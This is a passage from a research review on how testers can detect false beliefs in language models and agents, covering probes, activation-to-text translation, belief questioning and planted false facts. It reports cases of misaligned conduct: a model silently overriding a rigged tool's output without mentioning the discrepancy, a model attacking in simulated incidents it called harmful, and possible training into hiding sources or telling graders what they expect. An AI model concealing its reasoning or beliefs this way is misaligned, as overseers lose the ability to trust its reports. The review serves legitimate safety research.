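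Accuracy alone isn't enough to show that a probe detects what a model regards as true. Herrmann and Levinstein tested another team's probes, which were meant to detect whether a language model regarded a statement as true. The probes did well on statements such as "Paris is the capital of France", but when Herrmann and Levinstein added negated statements, such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy on a set of common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%. The probes had evidently learned something that coincided with truth only in the original statements.

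Coherence isn't enough either, because many things other than the model's beliefs are coherent, including what most Westerners believe, to take one of Herrmann and Levinstein's examples. Uniformity matters for finding false beliefs because a tester has to train the probe where the model's beliefs are known and apply it where they aren't. Herrmann and Levinstein cite some weak evidence against uniformity, from a study in which truth seemed to lie along different directions for positive and negative statements about cities.

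The grid map meets some of these criteria better than others. One probe worked across all five grid sizes, which shows modest uniformity. But the map was only roughly accurate, it often showed the agent in several cells at once, and attempts to show that the model used the map were unsuccessful.

Herrmann and Levinstein expect use to be hard to test in language models, because nobody fully understands how these models decide what to output or what goals they have, if any. Use is easier to test in the delivery robot because its goal is known. A tester can predict that lowering the robot's believed slip probability from 0.8 to 0.2 should make it cross the tile.

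### Translating activations into text

A probe can answer only the question that the tester thought to ask. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe a more open-ended method from the AI company Anthropic. One language model turns an activation into a few paragraphs of text, and a second tries to reconstruct the activation from the text alone. Training makes the average of this error as small as possible:

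|activation − reconstructed activation|²

The principle is similar to Tian and colleagues' round-trip check, which recovers actions from predicted states. The reconstructions captured 60% to 80% of the variation in the activations.

Other researchers train models to answer questions about activations, but they can use only examples where they already know the answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' main training stage doesn't need known answers, so it doesn't push the text towards the truth when the original model represents something false. However, they first trained both models on summaries of what the original model was reading, so some of the resulting text may describe the input instead of how the model interpreted it.

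The method helped explain a false belief in an early version of Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, which sometimes answered English messages in Russian or another language. The translated activations repeatedly mentioned the user's supposed native language long before the model began its answer. This led the researchers to suspect that the training data contained prompts translated into English with answers left in the original language, and they later found such data. The false belief was about the user rather than the environment's dynamics.

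In another test, the researchers rigged a calculator tool to return 492 when the right answer was 491. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the discrepancy. The translations indicated that it had worked out 491 beforehand and relied on that answer, and a separate method of tracing its computations supported this. Its behaviour alone might suggest instead that it had misread the tool's output.

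### How far to trust the translations

The translations often contain false details. For example, a translation produced from a text about Korean historical records named a source that wasn't in the text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that statements about general themes were more reliable than specific ones, and that statements were more likely to be true if they recurred at several points in the text. They could check only statements about what the model was reading, so the error rate for statements about its beliefs is unknown.

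Researchers can test a translation by editing it, converting the original and edited versions back into activations, and adding the difference to the model's own activations. In one experiment, the model's instructions indicated that it would be rewarded for even numbers, and it usually gave an even number although the user had asked for an odd one. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the translation made odd answers much more common, and a random edit had less effect. This comes closer than the grid map to a belief about how the environment responds to an action, although the belief was true. But when the researchers tried to change a planned rhyme from "rabbit" to "mouse", they succeeded only about half of the time.

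They also looked for signs that the model suspected it was being tested. Since they couldn't observe its real belief, they varied the situation in ways that should have strengthened or weakened this suspicion. Mentions of testing in the translations rose and fell as expected, even when the model's written answers hardly ever mentioned it. A tester could do the same with the delivery robot by wetting and drying the tile, but this would only show that the translations respond to water, not that they are right about what the robot expects on a dry tile.

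Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe preliminary work on another way of reading activations, a tool that identifies the concepts a model represents in its middle layers. In their tests, the tool found the intermediate steps of the model's reasoning more reliably than earlier versions did.

Methods like these are becoming more important because written reasoning is becoming less informative. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than its predecessors at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Lindsey sees this loss of readable reasoning as grounds to improve, test and deploy monitors that inspect activations directly. The December 2026 statement also describes a shift from trying to explain networks completely to work with nearer-term safety benefits.

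If a translation of the delivery robot's activations mentioned slipping, a developer would have good reason to test that belief with bets or edits. The robot might still hold the belief if the translation didn't mention it, because the translation leaves out part of what the activations contain.

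## Can a language agent be asked what it believes?

If the delivery robot ran on a language model, a tester could stop it in front of the dry tile and ask, "If you crossed this tile ten times, how often would you slip?" An answer of "about eight" would state the false belief in words that anyone could check against common sense. The tester wouldn't need to train a probe or record activations, but would still need to find out whether the answer describes what guides the robot's behavior.

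### Adding a question to the history

A language agent chooses each action by continuing a text that contains its instructions and everything it has done and observed so far. A tester can copy this text, add a question at the end and read the reply. The original run continues without the question, so asking doesn't disturb it.

The reply alone doesn't show how close the model came to giving the opposite one. Before producing a word, a language model gives every possible next word a score, called a *logit*. *Seeing Isn't Believing* compares the scores for "yes" and "no" after a history h and a question q:

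s(h, q) = logit of "yes" − logit of "no"

If s is 0, the two answers are equally likely. If s is 1, "yes" is about 2.7 times as likely as "no".

Some wordings push a model towards "yes" or "no" whatever has happened. The researchers measured this bias by asking the same question with no history, then subtracted it:

β(h, q) = s(h, q) − s(no history, q)

Suppose an agent has just seen a knife on the countertop, and the tester asks whether there is one. If s is 1 with the history and 2.5 without it, β is −1.5. The model would answer "yes", but its history has moved it towards "no", so the method counts its belief as wrong.

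This subtraction makes sense for questions about one particular kitchen, which the model can't answer without the history, but it could hide false beliefs about dynamics. If training has left the robot believing that dry tiles are slippery, it will say so with or without a history, and the subtraction will remove that belief from the score. Also asking the opposite question ("Does this tile give good grip?") and taking half the difference between the two scores would cancel a general preference for "yes" without removing the belief.

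The probability of an answer can also be ambiguous. If the robot gives "yes" a probability of 80% when asked whether it will slip, it may believe that it slips in eight crossings out of ten, or it may be 80% sure that the tile is one on which it always slips. Asking for a number of slips avoids this ambiguity.

### Belief inertia

The researchers used their method to study why agents ignore what they have just seen. They collected 100 such cases from ALFWorld, a simulated household that an agent explores through text. In one example, the agent sees a knife on the countertop and then writes that it still needs to find a knife. For each case, they asked about the neglected fact at three moments:

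- Before the action that revealed the fact, the agents had no strong belief either way.
- After the action, but before they saw its result, they had a strong and wrong belief.
- After they saw the result, the belief moved slightly towards the truth but stayed wrong.

The researchers call this *belief inertia*. It persisted in 95% of the cases when the agents received only their two most recent turns, so losing track of a long history doesn't fully explain it. But the researchers had chosen cases in which the agents ignored an observation, so the results don't show how often agents fail to update in general.

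The question asked at the second moment comes closest to testing a belief about dynamics, because the agent has to predict the result of its own action. But an agent that doesn't expect to see a knife may still understand kitchens well and have guessed wrong about this one.

To check their method, the researchers compared the agents' answers with what the agents wrote next in 100 cases. The answers matched 96% of the time when the agent's next thought implied "no", and 92% of the time when it implied "yes". This agreement is good, but the check compared the answers with the agents' reasoning, not their actions.

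Success rates rose when the researchers corrected the agents' beliefs, which is better evidence. They did this by adding a description of the true state to the agents' history, which also made their answers correct. But the description might have helped in other ways, for instance by mentioning facts the agents hadn't asked about.

### Writing the belief down before acting

The researchers then had agents go through three steps before every action, a procedure they call *Estimate-Verify-Update* (EVU). The agent writes what it expected its last action to do, compares this with what it observed, and writes a new summary of the situation, which it uses to choose its next action.

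Adding EVU to a method raised its success rate in every comparison. The average gain was about 3 percentage points for a large model that received only new instructions and about 10 points for small models trained to follow the procedure. Extra thinking alone doesn't explain the gain, because EVU succeeded on 49.8% of ALFWorld tasks, compared with 46.3% for an agent that reflected several times and wrote slightly more text.

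When the researchers asked about the neglected facts again, the agents answered correctly this time. Most of the improvement came after the agents had written their new summaries. This is partly expected, because the model could read the answer in the text it had just written.

The first step is the most useful for finding false beliefs about dynamics, because it makes the agent state what it thinks an action does. A tester could collect the mismatches and look for actions that keep producing them. However, EVU gives the agent the new observation before it writes its "expectation", so hindsight may influence what it writes. For a fair test, the agent should write its prediction before it acts.

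*ABBEL* (Lidayan, Bjorner and colleagues, 2025) also replaces an agent's history with a written summary of what it has found out. The stated belief therefore influences the next action. But the summary can't contain everything the model learned in training, so a robot could describe a dry tile accurately and still avoid it.

### Tracking the probability of the truth

An agent's beliefs can become much more accurate without changing its answer. In Twenty Questions, one player thinks of a word and the other tries to identify it by asking yes-or-no questions. A guesser that raises the probability it assigns to the right word from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100 has learned a lot, but may still guess another word.

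A tester who knows the word can follow this directly. Auzina, Strüber and colleagues (2026), in *Intrinsic Credit Assignment for Long Horizon Interaction*, define the belief bₜ as the probability that the model gives to the right word after the history up to turn t, and measure the change at each turn:

change in belief = log bₜ − log bₜ₋₁

The rise from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100 is a change of 4.6. For comparison, a question that rules out half the possibilities should double the probability of the right word, a change of 0.69.

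In 2025, *Measuring Belief Updates in Curious Agents* used the same kind of measure and found that Alibaba's open-weight Qwen3 models struggled to update their beliefs, even after controlling for question quality. Auzina and colleagues found that the beliefs of two small Qwen3 models rose steadily as the models read games played by another model, and rose more in games that ended in success. These results may be compatible, because a belief can rise on average but by much less than the evidence justifies.

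Auzina and colleagues also tested whether the measure was related to success. At each turn, they generated eight questions, got the answer to each, and kept the question that most raised the probability of the right word. Models won significantly more games this way. The method can't help an agent in real use because it requires the right word in advance, but the result shows that the measured belief is related to how well the agent plays.

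A tester could apply the same idea to the delivery robot by asking it about the tile after each crossing. A crossing without a slip is four times as likely if the slip probability is 0.2 as if it is 0.8, so it should raise the natural log of the robot's odds for 0.2 over 0.8 by about 1.4. A much smaller rise would suggest belief inertia.

### Planting false facts

None of these studies began with an agent known to hold a particular false belief. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) planted such beliefs on purpose. These planted beliefs are the closest thing to seeded faults for a language model.

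Their main method was *synthetic document finetuning* (SDF). For each false fact, an AI model wrote tens of thousands of articles, textbook passages and other documents set in a world where the fact is true. The researchers trained a language model, Llama 3.3 70B, on 40,000 of these mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages. They compared SDF with two simpler methods: stating the fact persuasively in the prompt, and editing the part of the network that seemed to store the original fact.

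They planted 24 facts of four kinds, and used a smaller model for a strict test of whether a probe could tell the planted facts from true ones:

| Kind of false fact | Example | Could the strict probe tell it from the truth? |
|---|---|---|
| Event after the model's training data ends | Indonesia withdrew its application to join the BRICS group in 2025 | No |
| Event before the training data ends | The golfer Dustin Johnson turned down the LIV tour in 2022 | In 2 of 5 cases |
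| Subtle technical error | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane | Yes |
| Obvious error | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Yes |

The researchers first tested whether models used the facts in tasks that didn't mention them. They taught one model that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F, then had it write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules for bakeries and estimate a bakery's maintenance costs. Models generally used the facts planted by SDF in such tasks, though less often when the fact was an obvious error. They also used facts given in the prompt, but direct editing mostly failed to affect how they did the tasks.

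The researchers then challenged the models in three ways. They told each model that it had just learned something false and should answer from common sense, gave it texts containing the planted fact and asked what was wrong, and had another AI argue against the fact for four turns. Models often gave up facts that came from the prompt, but most facts planted by SDF survived, and some models tried to persuade the other AI that it was mistaken. Longer reasoning didn't help either. One model's reasoning about cake temperatures included the common advice of 350°F, but its final answer was 450°F.

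The obviously false beliefs were the least stable. The model that had learned the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems, but recognised it as false when asked to find the mistake in a text. This suggests that a tester should ask about a belief in more than one way, including by asking the model to criticise it.

Unfortunately, that helps most with false beliefs that a person would notice anyway. Almost anyone who has studied some physics would object to an inverse cube law, but few people know what Roman concrete absorbs. The false beliefs that models defended most firmly were also ones an overseer would probably accept.

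An ordinary truth probe trained on general knowledge did no better at separating firm beliefs from weak ones. It classified most facts from the prompt as true, although the models abandoned many of them under pressure. The strict probe did better, but the researchers trained it on other facts planted in the same model. A tester looking for natural errors wouldn't have such facts. The probe may also have learned to recognise the style of the documents, which contained more expressions of surprise than ordinary web pages.

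### One model for many false beliefs

SDF requires a new round of training for each set of facts. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, tried to avoid this by training one model to believe whatever appears in a special field of its prompt. They trained Qwen3-8B on documents about thousands of false facts, putting the relevant fact in that field before each document, then tested the model on new false facts.

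They counted a response as showing belief only if it relied on the fact and never mentioned the prompt as its source. On simple questions, the share of such responses rose from 9% for the original model to 65% after training on 100 facts and 86% after training on 10,000. On some indirect tasks, the trained model did nearly as well as models trained by SDF on each fact individually, but it gave up its beliefs more easily when challenged.

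Sutradhar and Roger also translated the model's activations into words and measured how strongly words such as "false" and "wrong" appeared. The original model showed many signs of rejecting a false fact in its prompt, but the trained model processed it much like a true one.

They then rewarded the model for using the facts without mentioning where they came from. This raised its scores further on several tests but made them harder to interpret, because the model might have learned to hide the source rather than to believe the facts. The same would be true of any agent that developers reward for giving answers that score well on their belief test.

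A model like this could provide hundreds of seeded beliefs for testing ways of finding them. But a seeded belief is less certain than a seeded fault in an expert system. Someone who changes a rule in a satellite-battery program knows that the rule is now wrong, whereas someone who trains a model on false documents has to check whether the belief took hold, using the same questions, tasks and probes that the seeded belief is supposed to test. A tester might also find false beliefs that nobody intended to plant. Sutradhar and Roger found that models trained by SDF on one false fact became worse at telling real things from invented ones.

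### When the answer and the action differ

If a model contradicts itself in conversation, it may be impossible to say which statement it believes. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) suggests studying agents instead, because their actions provide further evidence. But an agent can also give a good answer and then act in a way that contradicts it.

*The belief-action gap in language model agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied this with GPT-OSS-20B, the model whose decoded maps Arghal and colleagues had examined. The model had to fetch a key and pass through a locked door in a 9×9 grid. The researchers had a list of 38 questions to ask about each position. Some were about the current state, such as whether there was a wall to the left, and others were about dynamics, such as whether the agent would hit a wall or have the key after a particular move.

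On 33 positions chosen for studying failures, the model's most likely answer was right for 93.9% of questions about neighbouring walls and 67.4% of questions about whether the key was next to it. When the researchers sampled ten answers and took the most common one, both figures rose to 97%. A tester who used only the most likely answer would have recorded about 43 false beliefs about the key in 132 questions, while one who took the most common of ten answers would have recorded 4.

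In three other decisions, the agent tried to walk into a wall or another blocked cell. When the researchers asked, it correctly reported each time that the way was blocked. A tester would have concluded from the answers that the agent knew about the obstacle, but something else had determined the move. Three cases are too few to show how common this is. Okcu and colleagues point out that a separate question may bring out information that the model didn't use when it made its decision.

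The model's preferred move changed 682 times while it was reasoning, but only 14 of those changes (2%) came with a switch between right and wrong in any of six answers about the current state. The answers still slightly improved predictions of when the model was about to change from a good choice to a bad one.

The agent's own written reasoning had a much stronger effect. When the researchers added a sentence saying that the model's second choice was correct, the model switched to it in at least 90% of cases. If the model was already very sure of its first choice, it switched in 62.5% of cases. An unrelated sentence changed the choice in about 10% of cases. A tester should look for false beliefs in what an agent writes while deciding, then change the text to see whether the action changes. Cloos and colleagues did something similar when they erased Agent 7's note about stacking blocks, and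 the agent then built taller towers.

In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, a 2026 study for the UK AI Security Institute, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues studied simulated replays of a security incident. They found that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 often attacked even where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people.

### Answering as a person would

Developers often train language models on human judgements of their answers, and this could separate the answers from the models' beliefs. Suppose people grade the delivery robot's answers about what is happening around it. There are two ways it could learn to get good grades:

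- *Direct answering*: work out the situation using its own world model, translate the result into human concepts, and report it.
- *Imitation*: work out what a person would conclude from the available evidence, and say that.

Direct answering and imitation give different answers only when people are wrong, so grades on questions people get right can't distinguish them. Suppose a camera shows a parcel on a shelf, but the robot can tell from the weight that the box is empty. Direct answering gives "there is no parcel" and imitation gives "there is a parcel". A grader who sees only the camera image will prefer the second answer.

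Imitation might also be easier to learn, because it requires a model of how people interpret evidence, which a robot that works with people may need anyway. To answer directly, the robot would have to translate its concepts into human ones, which could be complicated.

This would be bad for common-sense checks. If the robot believes that it slips on the dry tile eight times in ten and says so, graders will mark the answer wrong. Training might then correct the belief, or it might change only the answer. If only the answer changes, the robot tells people what they already think and keeps taking the detour. An overseer who shares the graders' views will never object to its answers, so the hit rate and the false alarm rate are both 0, which makes J 0 as well. Errors that people share would also be hidden, because the robot would say that a parcel falls straight down whether or not it believed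 this.

One reply is that the translation may be simple, because language models learn from human writing and so probably represent tiles and slipping in much the same terms as people do. This is plausible for everyday objects but less so for things people have no concepts for.

Another reply is that a hidden error matters only if it eventually has effects people care about, and people can notice those effects. They might notice the robot's detours, for example. But if the false belief concerns a rare accident, the first visible effect could be the accident.

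Developers could also give graders more cameras, more time or help from other AI systems, making it harder to get good grades by imitating a poorly informed person. This should make the answers more accurate, but not necessarily more informative about the robot's own mistakes, because an imitator would then answer like a well-informed person and hide its false beliefs even better.

A fourth idea is to check when the robot's answers change. Suppose someone gradually makes a faked camera image less convincing. An imitator should change its answer when a person would notice the fake, while a robot that answers directly should report the fake as soon as it can tell. But the tester needs to know when the robot can tell, which is the kind of thing the question was meant to reveal.

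The experiments with planted facts don't rule out that models imitate people. The models openly said that cakes bake at 450°F, but people in the synthetic documents believe this too. A model that had learned from the documents what bakers think would give the same answer as one that had learned something about cakes.

To distinguish an agent's own beliefs from what people believe, a tester could give it a false belief through experience instead of documents. For example, a delivery robot could train on dry tiles that make it slip 80% of the time, then move to a building where the rate is 20%. The tester would ask it whether dry tiles are safe and have it bet on whether it will slip. If it says the tiles are safe but bets on slipping, its answers reflect what people believe rather than its own belief, which shows in its bets.
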